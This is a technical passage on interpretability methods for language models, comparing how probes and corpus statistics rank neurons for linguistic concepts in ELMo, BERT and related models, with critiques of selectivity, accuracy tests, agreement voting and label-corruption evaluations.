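They trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences. One was linear, and another was a small neural network (an MLP) with one hidden layer. They also tested restricted versions. The restricted linear probe could use only ten weighted sums of the activations, and the restricted MLP had a much smaller hidden layer. The results in per cent were:

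| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the full MLP also learns the random labels almost perfectly. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe memorises less but still gets 71% of the random labels right. Training on fewer sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training and was the most common way to restrain probes, mostly did not make them more selective.

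Memorisation can also distort comparisons. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because words are easier to identify there. Two neuron rankings could differ in accuracy for the same reason, if the neurons in one list identify words more precisely.

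Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes one for a part-of-speech dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probe accuracy.

### Doubts about selectivity

Selectivity isolates the probe's contribution only if the activations contain no information about the random labels. But activations contain information about word identity, which a probe can use to learn those labels, and this information is easier to extract from some layers than others. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scored about 71% on the control task with ELMo's first layer, 65% with its second, and 76% with an untrained network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new prompt-based probe was the least selective of those compared on the control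 task, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is too easy to resemble a real language task. A lookup table with no trained weights can solve it by returning each word's label from the training text and guessing the most common label for new words. If 3% of the test tokens are new words and the most common label covers 15% of tokens, the table is right about 97% of the time. High control accuracy therefore doesn't require a complicated probe.

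This is a fair objection to using selectivity as a measure of a probe's complexity, but memorisation is still a concern. A similar lookup table also does well on the real labels, and the classifiers that Dalvi and colleagues trained are often only slightly more accurate. In those cases, recognising words could account for nearly all of the classifiers' accuracy.

### Crossing rankings with classifiers

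Antverg and Belinkov argue that the usual test doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. Earlier studies evaluated each ranking with the probe that produced it, so a strong probe could make a poor ranking look good.

To separate the two, they tested seven rankings with both a linear classifier and a Gaussian one. Three of the rankings were Probeless, the ranking by a linear classifier's weights, and the Gaussian classifier's greedy ranking. Three more reversed these, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and the last was a random order. For each of the 14 combinations of ranking and classifier, they trained the classifier on the top $k$ neurons, for values of $k$ up to 150.

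Antverg and Belinkov ran the experiment on layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT and XLM-R. The languages were Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The 13 attributes were animacy, aspect, case, definiteness, gender, mood, number, part of speech, person, polarity, possession, tense and voice. Not every language had usable data for every attribute, so there were 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer for each model. They left out attribute values expressed by fewer than 100 distinct words, which mostly removed function words and made memorisation harder.

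In almost half of the configurations, all three rankings in their proper order beat the random order, which beat all three reversed rankings. This is the result one would hope for, and Antverg and Belinkov call it the standard pattern.

In the other configurations, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some of these, labeled G>L, the Gaussian classifier, once it had enough neurons, was more accurate with a random or even reversed ranking than the linear classifier was with its own ranking in the proper order. Comparing only these accuracies could therefore lead someone to prefer a ranking that puts the supposedly worst neurons first.

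The remaining configurations followed the opposite pattern, L>G. The Gaussian classifier modelled the activations badly, and its accuracy sometimes fell as neurons were added. The linear classifier did better with neurons in random or reversed order than the Gaussian classifier did with its own top-ranked neurons. Russian animacy in layer 2 of XLM-R is an example.

Antverg and Belinkov set their clustering algorithm to sort the configurations into three clusters, so the number of patterns is not a finding. The patterns are not specific to one model, since most configurations followed the same pattern in both models.

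### Why the Gaussian classifier does well

Given the same neurons, the Gaussian classifier was usually more accurate than the linear one. It was significantly better for six of the seven rankings with ten neurons, and for five of them with 50 or 150 neurons. But beyond a certain number of neurons, it was less selective than the linear classifier for every ranking and every configuration in both models. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that some of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy comes from memorising words.

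This is plausible because, with 150 neurons, the Gaussian classifier fits 11,325 variances and covariances for each value of an attribute, while the linear classifier fits 150 weights and a constant. Most part-of-speech configurations also followed the G>L pattern. Parts of speech include many closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, for which memorising a short list of words works well.

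The classifier may memorise words using any sufficiently large set of neurons, including a random one, so its accuracy can be high even if the ranking contributes little. Such memorisation doesn't necessarily mean that the Gaussian ranking is bad.

### Which ranking comes out ahead

A fairer comparison keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov did this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one combination beats another consistently across the 156 configurations. For multilingual BERT, their tests put the three rankings in this order, from best to worst:

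| Neurons | With the linear classifier | With the Gaussian classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian, Probeless, linear | Gaussian, Probeless, linear |
| 50 | Linear, Gaussian, Probeless | Gaussian, linear, Probeless |
| 150 | Linear, Probeless, Gaussian | Gaussian, linear, Probeless |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian ranking is best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking for large ones, while Probeless is "usually behind the other two". Their tests support the conclusion about small sets well, because both classifiers put the three rankings in the same order at ten neurons. The conclusion about large sets holds only with the linear classifier, since the Gaussian ranking is best at every size with the Gaussian classifier.

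With 50 or more neurons, each classifier is most accurate with its own ranking, as one would expect if tests are biased towards methods similar to themselves. It is hard to say which classifier is more reliable at these sizes, because the Gaussian classifier undervalues neurons that are not normally distributed and the linear classifier cannot use information in the covariances.

Probeless also does better than the summary suggests. With ten neurons, it beats the linear ranking under both classifiers, including the linear one. One possible reason is that the largest weights can belong to neurons that help only in combination with lower-ranked ones.

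These tests measure how consistently one ranking beats another, and a ranking can win consistently by a small margin. They also treat the 156 configurations as independent, although the three layers for a given language and attribute use the same words. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the significance levels suggest.

### Accuracy on parts of speech in BERT

Fan and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test on BERT. They used 20 parts of speech, each with 204 to 6,660 words. For each part of speech, they trained a linear classifier without penalties to separate its words from an equal number of other words, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all parts of speech and layers.

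| Neurons | Ridge | Lasso | Probeless | IoU | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

One of the two conclusions Fan and colleagues draw from these figures is that evaluating rankings with a classifier gives an advantage to rankings that came from a classifier. The evidence for this is weak. Ridge leads Probeless by two or three points, but Lasso leads Probeless by only one point at 30 and 50 neurons and ties with it at 70 and 100. Ridge's lead could also reflect a better ranking, because a classifier can select neurons that complement each other and a corpus statistic cannot. Testing the rankings with a second kind of classifier would have helped to show whether the lead came from bias or from a better ranking.

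They also conclude that the classifier can memorise, because 100 random neurons reach 0.92. This is plausible, but the figures don't show it without a control task. Random neurons can also do well because the information is spread widely through the layer. In the earlier example of a concept that shifts all 768 neurons equally, a classifier using any 100 of them still gets 76% of words right without memorising anything. For some tags, the two explanations can't be separated. The tag "TO", for example, applies only to the word "to", so recognising the concept is the same as recognising the word.

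Whatever the explanation for the random column, the other columns should be compared with it. With 100 neurons, Probeless has an accuracy of 0.96, only four points above random. With 30 neurons, its accuracy is lower, at 0.92, but its lead over random is 11 points.

The gap shrinks in larger sets because there are fewer errors left to remove, so it doesn't show that rankings stop mattering. Using the Ridge ranking instead of random neurons removes about three quarters of the errors at both 30 and 100 neurons, and using Probeless removes between half and three fifths. The figures for 100 neurons are less certain because rounding to two decimals matters more when the error rates are small.

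### The defence of accuracy

Despite these problems, accuracy does distinguish good rankings from very bad ones. Antverg and Belinkov found that, for each ranking, both classifiers were significantly more accurate with the neurons in their ranked order than in a random order. They were also significantly more accurate with a random order than with the ranking reversed. These results cover all the configurations taken together, including those where the choice of classifier had a large effect. The differences would be hard to explain if the rankings contained no information about the attribute.

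Comparing a ranking with its own reversal is still a weak test, because the ranking only has to place informative neurons above uninformative ones more often than not. All three rankings pass, so the test can't help a researcher choose among them. It also doesn't show that a method's top ten neurons are the best ten.

A better defence is that accuracy is the right measure when the aim is to find a small set of neurons that suffices to predict the concept. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues argue that a very small set would be easier to analyse by hand. Durrani and colleagues want to feed a few of a model's activations into another system instead of retraining the whole model. For this use, accuracy on new text is what matters, and even memorised words are useful if they come up again.

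Durrani and colleagues also measure selectivity before and after choosing neurons, to address the objection about memorisation. Accuracies here are in per cent, and the selected sets are the smallest sufficient ones they found for BERT.

| Task | Neurons | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All 9,984 | 96.0 | 14.5 |
| Part of speech | Top 400 | 95.9 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags | All 9,984 | 92.1 | 5.8 |
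| Semantic tags | Top 400 | 92.1 | 27.2 |
| CCG supertags | All 9,984 | 92.2 | 7.3 |
| CCG supertags | Top 1,500 | 92.4 | 15.1 |

For parts of speech, using only 400 selected neurons lowered accuracy on the control task from about 82% to 64% and barely changed accuracy on the real task. Durrani and colleagues take the higher selectivity, which is the gap between the two accuracies, as evidence that their selection works. They don't report selectivity for 400 random neurons, which would probably raise it too, because a classifier with fewer inputs has fewer weights with which to memorise. Their results are therefore better evidence for using small sets of neurons than for their particular ranking.

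### Where accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy is a poor guide for researchers who want to list every neuron that responds to a concept, because it penalises redundancy. Suppose neurons J and K are exact copies, and their mean activation is 2 higher for words that express the concept than for other words. Neuron M is independent of them, with a difference of 1, and all three have unit variance. If half the words express the concept, a classifier using J and K is right 84% of the time, while one using J and M is right 87% of the time. A two-neuron test therefore favours J and M, although J and K respond most strongly. Near-copies are common in BERT, so this probably lowers the scores of Probeless, which tends to list them together.

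High accuracy also doesn't show that every neuron on the list is relevant. For example, a classifier using only the sentiment neuron was almost as accurate as one using all the units. A list with that neuron and 29 irrelevant ones would therefore score about as well as a list of 30 sentiment neurons. To check individual entries, a researcher has to look at each neuron's activations, for example with a standardised difference in means.

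Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. The neurons may contain little information, or the probe may be unable to extract it, as with the Gaussian classifier on activations that are not normally distributed. High accuracy on new text shows that the neurons and the probe together suffice for the task. A control task can help to determine whether the neurons carry the concept itself or just the identity of words.

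### Making the test more reliable

The most useful safeguard is to test every ranking with at least two different classifiers. If the rankings come out in the same order with both, as they did when Antverg and Belinkov used ten neurons, the result is unlikely to be due to one ranking suiting one classifier. If the orders differ, researchers should report both.

Every comparison also needs a random baseline with the same number of neurons, ideally averaged over several draws, because one random set may be unusually good or bad. The gap in accuracy between the top-ranked neurons and random ones is better evidence of the ranking's quality than raw accuracy is. Testing the reversed ranking is also useful, mainly for catching methods that have failed outright.

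Small sets of neurons are better for comparing rankings because a classifier with few inputs can memorise less. Large sets also hide differences near the top of the list. If two rankings have the same top 100 neurons, they get the same score at $k = 100$, even if one puts the best of those neurons first and the other puts them last. Measuring accuracy at several small values of $k$ avoids this.

Running the control task on the chosen neurons, and on an equal number of random ones, would show whether a ranking scores higher because its neurons make words easier to identify. Testing the probe only on words absent from its training text is more direct. The probe then cannot use memorised labels, although it may still benefit from similarities between words, such as a shared ending. This check would not work for closed classes, which have too few words to split between training and testing.

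These precautions make accuracy a better measure of what a probe can read from the neurons, but they don't show whether the language model uses those neurons. When Antverg and Belinkov altered the chosen neurons inside multilingual BERT, the neurons chosen by Probeless usually had the strongest effect on the attribute, even though Probeless trailed in most of the accuracy tests. Fan and colleagues scored each ranking mainly by its agreement with the others rather than by accuracy.

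## How far the methods pick the same neurons

Since nobody has a correct list of neurons for a concept, and accuracy measured with a classifier depends partly on the classifier, Fan and colleagues propose comparing the methods with one another. They hypothesize that neurons found by several methods are more informative than neurons found by only one, so a ranking scores high when it agrees with the others. The idea comes from voting theory, which researchers in information retrieval also use to combine search results.

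### How the vote works

Fan and colleagues compared six methods: Probeless and the IoU ranking, which score neurons on the corpus, and Lasso, Ridge, LCA and the Gaussian method, which train a classifier. They ran each method on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, one layer of 768 neurons at a time. Their concepts were 20 parts of speech, ten chunking tags (such as the start of a noun phrase) and three semantic tags. They took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and averaged the results over the three sizes.

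The overlap $o(A,B)$ of two lists is their intersection over union, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This gives lower figures than the share of neurons in common. Two lists of equal length have an overlap of 0.33 if they share half of their neurons and 0.43 if they share 60%.

AvgOverlap is a method's average overlap with the other methods:

$$\text{AvgOverlap}(m) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} o(S_m, S_{m'}),$$

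where $M$ is the number of methods and $S_m$ is method $m$'s list.

NeuronVote first combines the other methods' lists into one. A neuron gets the most points for first place on a list and fewer for each place below, and the neurons with the highest totals form the combined list. The score is the tested method's overlap with that list. Suppose three other methods produce the lists 7, 4, 9; 4, 2, 7; and 5, 4, 1, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Neuron 4 gets seven points, neuron 7 gets four and neuron 5 gets three, so the combined list is 4, 7, 5. A tested method that picked 4, 7 and 8 has a NeuronVote of 2/4, or 0.5. Its overlaps with the three separate lists are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so its AvgOverlap is 0.4. NeuronVote is usually higher because the combined list drops neurons that only one method ranks highly.

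Fan and colleagues introduced NeuronVote to give a method more credit when other methods also pick its top-ranked neuron than when they pick its tenth. The score only partly achieves this, because it takes into account the order of the other methods' lists but not the order of the tested method's own list.

Chance agreement is low. Two random lists of 10 neurons out of 768 share 0.13 neurons on average, lists of 30 share 1.2, and lists of 50 share 3.3. The mean overlap across the three sizes is about 0.02. The random ranking that Fan and colleagues included scored 0.021 on both measures.

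### Agreement in BERT

For parts of speech in BERT, the average scores were:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All six methods, including the Gaussian one, agree with the others far more than chance would produce. Fan and colleagues say in the abstract of the published paper that the methods share "over 60% of their rankings", but the AvgOverlap scores for BERT don't support this as a general statement. Even Probeless's score of 0.269 means that it shares only about 42% of its neurons with a typical other method.

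The claim comes from comparing the methods in pairs. In BERT, Probeless and LCA overlapped by up to 66%, LCA and Lasso by up to 64%, and Probeless and Lasso by 55%. Probeless and IoU overlapped by at most 30%, and Ridge overlapped with every other method by at most 29%. These percentages are probably intersection over union as well, although Fan and colleagues define the pairwise figure as the plain intersection of two lists. If the percentages were the share of neurons in common, the random ranking should score about 3.9%, the average for random lists of these sizes, but Fan and colleagues report less than 3%. If they are intersection over union, Probeless and LCA shared up to about 80% of their neurons.

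A further set of results gives a more complete picture. When only one method votes, NeuronVote is simply the overlap of two lists, and Fan and colleagues report such scores for all but one of the pairs:

| | LCA | Lasso | Ridge | IoU | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.110 |
| LCA | | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.216 | 0.096 |
| Lasso | | | 0.237 | 0.195 | 0.092 |
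| Ridge | | | | 0.160 | – |
| IoU | | | | | 0.085 |

Only the three pairs formed by Probeless, LCA and Lasso exceed 0.43, the level at which two lists share 60% of their neurons. Every other pair in the table shares 43% or less. The "over 60%" figure therefore holds only among these three methods.

Probeless's five scores average 0.33, higher than its reported AvgOverlap of 0.269. The averages for LCA, Lasso and IoU are also about a fifth higher than reported. Counting the random ranking as a sixth voter would explain most of the difference, so the published AvgOverlap scores may slightly understate how much the real methods agree.

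### Why the split doesn't follow the two families

Methods from the same family don't necessarily agree more than methods from different families. Probeless, which is corpus-based, agrees much more with the classifier-based methods LCA and Lasso than with IoU, the other corpus-based method. LCA agrees more with Probeless than with Ridge, which is also classifier-based. The five reported pairs among the four classifier-based methods have an average overlap of 0.24, while the eight pairs that mix the families average 0.25.

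On the conference poster, Fan and colleagues highlight the agreement between Probeless and LCA because the two methods work differently. But a strong penalty pulls a classifier's ranking towards the difference in means, as the analysis of covariance showed, so the penalty accounts for some of the agreement. Fan and colleagues set both the absolute-value and the squared penalty to 0.01 for every concept. In the original LCA experiments, an absolute-value penalty of 0.001 already had a large effect, but a squared penalty of 0.001 did not. If the penalties are on a comparable scale in the two studies, LCA with these settings is close to plain Lasso, and the rankings from both are pulled towards the Probeless ranking. Ridge would then be only lightly penalised, which would explain why it agrees less. Repeating the comparison with several penalty strengths would show how much of the agreement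 depends on this choice.

Probeless and IoU may agree so little because IoU misses neurons whose activation drops when the concept is present. Classifier rankings include these neurons. Although Fan and colleagues write Probeless's score with a sign, Probeless probably included them too, since it could otherwise hardly share more than two thirds of its neurons with LCA. If such neurons make up about half of Probeless's list, IoU could match at most about half of the list, and it matches 43%. Fan and colleagues suggest another reason, that IoU may select neurons that stay above the threshold whatever the word.

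### Other layers, models and tasks

Fan and colleagues' main results cover three layers of each model on each task. Probeless has the highest NeuronVote in 23 of the 27 combinations, although they write that it has the highest agreement across all layers and models. LCA beats it in layer 1 of BERT on parts of speech and in layers 1 and 6 of BERT on semantic tags. Ridge beats it in the last layer of XLM-R on semantic tags.

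The exceptions are more common in the full results for parts of speech in BERT, which cover the token embedding and all twelve layers. LCA scores higher than Probeless in nine of these 13, but their averages over all 13 are nearly equal (0.533 for LCA and 0.535 for Probeless), mainly because LCA's score drops sharply in the last layer. In RoBERTa and XLM-R, Probeless scores higher in every layer.

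The last layer reduces agreement for some methods much more than for others. The NeuronVote scores for parts of speech were:

| Model | Layer | Probeless | LCA | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 0.550 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.405 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.515 | 0.391 | 0.395 | 0.360 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 0.589 | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.491 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.510 |
| XLM-R | 6 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.471 | 0.446 |
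| XLM-R | 12 | 0.497 | 0.373 | 0.267 | 0.455 |

Fan and colleagues attribute this to highly correlated neurons in the last layer. The explanation is plausible because Lasso treats such neurons differently than Ridge and Probeless do. Ridge's scores rise slightly in the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, which also fits the explanation.

They also conclude that Probeless is the most reliable method, which doesn't follow. Two lists can contain different near-copies and still be equally informative, so the drop doesn't show which list got worse.

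Differences of one or two hundredths between these scores mean little, because the published figures contain several inconsistencies. LCA's scores for BERT layers 1, 6 and 12 average 0.479, but the summary for the same three layers gives 0.514. The last-layer AvgOverlap scores of Probeless, LCA, Lasso and the Gaussian method are identical to three decimals in BERT and XLM-R, which suggests a copying error. In XLM-R, the Gaussian method's NeuronVote is between 0.118 and 0.153 in layers 1, 6 and 12, but at most 0.051 in every other layer. The overall pattern is large enough to hold despite such errors.

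### Is agreement a sign of being right?

A vote among methods is good evidence when each method is right more often than chance and the methods make their mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful here, because four of the six methods are classifiers, and three of those are the same logistic regression with different penalties. Lasso and LCA differ only by a squared penalty and share about two thirds of their neurons, so a neuron that gets a vote from one often gets a vote from the other.

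Suppose three of five methods always produce the same list of neurons, and the other two each produce a list that overlaps with no other. Each of the three gets an AvgOverlap of 0.5 and each of the other two gets 0, even if one of those two is exactly right. Adding more variants of the popular method would raise its score without adding any evidence.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call such a group of voters a "lobby". They also accept that a method which finds an entirely different set of good neurons would score badly. In response, they include many methods that differ in theory and publish the pairwise overlaps so that readers can spot a lobby. They consider the second problem "more theoretical than practical" when the voters are diverse.

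They also support the result by changing which methods vote. To compare Probeless with LCA, they remove both from the vote and score them against every combination of the remaining four methods. Probeless scores higher with 12 of the 15 combinations, and LCA scores higher with Lasso alone, Lasso and Ridge, and Lasso and the Gaussian method. In the same test against Lasso and against IoU, Probeless scores higher with every combination.

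This answers one version of the objection well. Probeless leads LCA with all seven combinations of voters that exclude Lasso, so its lead doesn't depend on the lobby, which favours LCA. Fan and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable where LCA wins, but LCA's lead with Lasso as the only voter (0.516 against 0.449) is larger than any lead Probeless has. The test shows that Probeless is the most typical of these six methods, but it can't show that the most typical list is the most accurate, because the voters always come from the same six.

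Fan and colleagues tested their new method, Mean Select, on BERT. It scored 0.464, 0.476 and 0.402 on NeuronVote in layers 1, 6 and 12, which they treat as a reason for confidence in it. But Mean Select is Probeless divided by a measure of spread, and Probeless was one of the methods NeuronVote compares it with. Mean Select also scores higher than Probeless on AvgOverlap in every BERT layer except the last. A new method can therefore score well by being a small variation on an old one, and a method that corrects a mistake common to all the others would score badly.

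The methods may also agree because they share a bias. If activations aren't standardised, Probeless and a penalised classifier can both favour neurons with large activations, and might then list the same few neurons for almost any concept. Comparing Probeless's list for one part of speech with LCA's list for an unrelated one would help test this. If these lists also overlap well above 0.02, part of the agreement is unrelated to the concept.

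Disagreement between methods isn't a clear sign of error either. The Gaussian method shares at most about a fifth of its neurons with any method it was compared with, which is fairly close to the case that Fan and colleagues consider theoretical. They connect its low score with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that the Gaussian classifier memorises words. But that finding concerns the classifier's accuracy more than its ranking of neurons, and the ranking performed best in Antverg and Belinkov's tests with ten neurons. The method's greedy search skips neurons that nearly duplicate those already chosen, so its list can be unusual and still predict the concept well. Similarly, Ridge's neurons gave the most accurate classifiers in Fan and colleagues' own study, but its NeuronVote score is no higher than IoU's.

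### A second comparison in BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, compared a classifier-based selection with a corpus-based one on a very different concept, whether a language model or a person wrote a text. They took texts from RAID, a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, and studied six generators separately, with 7,500 texts for each. For every text, they recorded the vectors from all 12 layers for the special marker that BERT places at the start of the input. They combined these vectors, which gave 9,216 neurons, and standardised each neuron.

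The classifier-based selection used a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty and kept every neuron with a nonzero weight. The corpus-based selection used each neuron's AUC, the probability that its activation is higher for a random machine-written text than for a random human-written one. A neuron unrelated to authorship has an AUC of 0.5. This selection kept neurons with an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a strict significance test.

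Blicharz and Grunwald report overlaps between 0.05 and 0.19 and conclude that the two criteria select largely different neurons. The set sizes suggest a different reading. For MPT, for example, the Lasso list has 61 neurons and the AUC list has 784, so the overlap could not exceed 0.08 even if the AUC list contained every Lasso neuron. The approximate number of shared neurons can be worked out from the overlap and the sizes:

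| Generator | Lasso neurons | AUC neurons | Overlap | Shared neurons | Share of Lasso list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.127 | 64 | 86% |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.054 | 43 | 71% |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.139 | 45 | 71% |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.148 | 38 | 66% |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.185 | 17 | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.096 | 15 | 18% |

For four of the six generators, most of the Lasso neurons are also on the AUC list. Lasso mainly chooses a small subset of the individually informative neurons, as expected when many of them duplicate each other. The conclusion that the methods choose different neurons holds only for GPT-2 and Cohere. For these two generators, most Lasso neurons have an AUC between 0.3 and 0.7, so they may be only weakly related to authorship, or useful mainly in combination with others. Intersection over union is a poor measure of overlap between lists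 of such different lengths. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the length of the lists.

Blicharz and Grunwald also refitted the Lasso classifier on different random samples of texts to measure how much its lists vary. With 2,000 texts per sample, two lists for the same generator had an average overlap of between 0.46 and 0.62. With 7,500 texts, the average rose to between 0.68 and 0.75, but these samples came from a pool of about 10,000, so any two shared most of their texts. This self-agreement is a more useful ceiling for comparing methods than a perfect score of 1. For example, the overlap of 0.52 between Probeless and LCA may not be much lower than the overlap between two Lasso lists from different samples of text.

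### A probe as the judge

To compare the two selections, Blicharz and Grunwald trained a separate classifier with a Ridge penalty on all 9,216 neurons and then left it unchanged. They replaced groups of neurons with their average values and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost, in percentage points:

| Generator | Loss for Lasso neurons | Loss for AUC neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
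| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| MPT | 0.05 | 6.90 |
| Mistral | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Cohere | 1.06 | 0.28 |

They describe these figures as the losses from removing every neuron except the selected ones, so they count a small loss in a selection's favour. This description is almost certainly wrong, because the Lasso losses are identical to those in their main experiment, where they removed the selected neurons themselves. In another experiment they did remove everything outside a similar Lasso set, and the results imply losses of about 2 to 8 points.

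On the corrected reading, a small loss means that the classifier depends very little on the selected neurons. Removing 784 neurons will usually do more harm than removing 61, so the figures don't show that Lasso is better. The comparison is fairest for GPT-2, where the lists have 85 and 86 neurons and both losses are negligible. For Cohere, the smaller loss for AUC shows that the classifier relied more on the Lasso neurons, of which there were about twice as many, although Blicharz and Grunwald take it as a success for AUC.

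They also used activation patching. They replaced the values of the Lasso neurons in a human-written text's recorded activations with those from a machine-written text of the same genre, then checked whether the Ridge classifier's output changed. Between 1.1% and 8.2% of human-written texts were reclassified as machine-written, 10 to 16 times as many as when they swapped the same number of random neurons. In the opposite direction, between 0.7% and 5.7% were reclassified, 7 to 12 times as many as with random neurons. In one example from the Cohere texts, swapping 62 values raised the estimated probability of machine authorship from 0.7% to 65%.

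These results give little evidence about which ranking is better, because Blicharz and Grunwald patched Lasso neurons and random ones but not the AUC neurons. The Ridge classifier that judged the swaps is also linear and was trained on the same labels as the Lasso classifier, so neurons that matter to one should usually matter to the other. The swaps altered recorded activations after BERT had finished running, so they test which neurons the Ridge classifier relies on, not how BERT uses them.

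### Tests with a known answer

A better way to judge a score is to test it on cases where the right answer is known. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this for 18 statistics used to measure how well a concept describes a neuron. They took a neuron and a concept that fits it, corrupted the concept's labels, and checked whether the score fell.

The missing labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A statistic passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations of neurons that match their concept perfectly.

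The statistics behind the corpus-based rankings had these results on real networks, as the percentage of neurons whose score fell:

| Statistic | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (Probeless) | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fails |
| AUC, as Blicharz and Grunwald use it | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Passes |
| Average precision, as Suau and colleagues use it | 99.2 | 95.6 | Borderline |
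| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes |

Three other statistics pass: cosine similarity, the F1 score (which always ranks candidates in the same order as IoU), and average precision for predicting the neuron's activity from the concept. Suau and colleagues use average precision for predicting the concept from the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version borderline because it failed in simulations where half of the inputs had the concept.

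Most failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, and the concept is present in a fraction $\gamma$ of the inputs. The difference in means between labelled and unlabelled inputs is 1. If half of the concept's labels are removed, the mean over the labelled inputs stays at 1, but the mean over the unlabelled inputs rises from 0 to $\gamma/(2-\gamma)$ because they now include the inputs that lost their labels. When $\gamma$ is 0.001, the difference in means falls by only 0.0005, whereas IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 for any $\gamma$.

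This reverses the order from the vote, where Probeless came first and IoU was well behind. However, Oikarinen and colleagues compare concepts for a fixed neuron, while a neuron ranking compares neurons for a fixed concept. The fault still carries over to some extent. The rarest part of speech in Fan and colleagues' data, the plural proper noun, covers 204 of 40,137 words. If one neuron outputs 1 on exactly those words and another also outputs 1 on 204 unrelated words, their differences in means are 1 and 0.995, a gap that noise could easily hide, while their IoU scores are 1 and 0.5. The problem is much smaller when the contrast set is about as large as the set of concept words, as it can be when past-tense verbs are compared with present-tense ones.

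Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the statistics on units whose concept is known, mostly in the final layer of a classifier, where training assigns each unit a class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how reliably the correct pairings scored highest, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88. IoU scored 0.81, AUC 0.76, and both the difference in means and the borderline version of average precision about 0.70. The researchers caution that final-layer units may differ systematically from those in hidden layers, and that passing the label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good statistic.

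For neuron rankings, the success of correlation is better news for Probeless than it seems. The correlation between a neuron's activation and a yes-or-no concept is

$$r_n = \frac{\mu(C) - \mu(\hat{C})}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the neuron's standard deviation over all words and $p$ is the share of words that express the concept. The square root is the same for every neuron when the concept is fixed. Ranking neurons by correlation therefore gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the standardised difference in means. In the example of the plural proper noun, the correlations are 1 and 0.71, so dividing by the standard deviation is enough to separate the two neurons clearly.

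All 18 statistics score one unit at a time, so these tests can't be used to compare corpus-based rankings with classifier-based ones. Researchers could make that comparison on the same final-layer units by ranking all of them for each class with Probeless, Lasso and the Gaussian method, then checking how near the top each method places the unit that belongs to that class.

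## Whether the model uses the chosen neurons

A neuron can track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the language model's output. Suppose neurons J and K always have the same activation, but the later layers use only J. Both neurons get the same corpus score, and a classifier can't distinguish them by their activations, so K can rank first even though it doesn't affect the output.

Both families of ranking methods measure only what Antverg and Belinkov call encoded information, which is anything that can be read from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. The methods rely only on activations and labels, so replacing every layer after the seventh would not change the rankings for layer 7. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to alter neurons while the model runs and see how the output changes.

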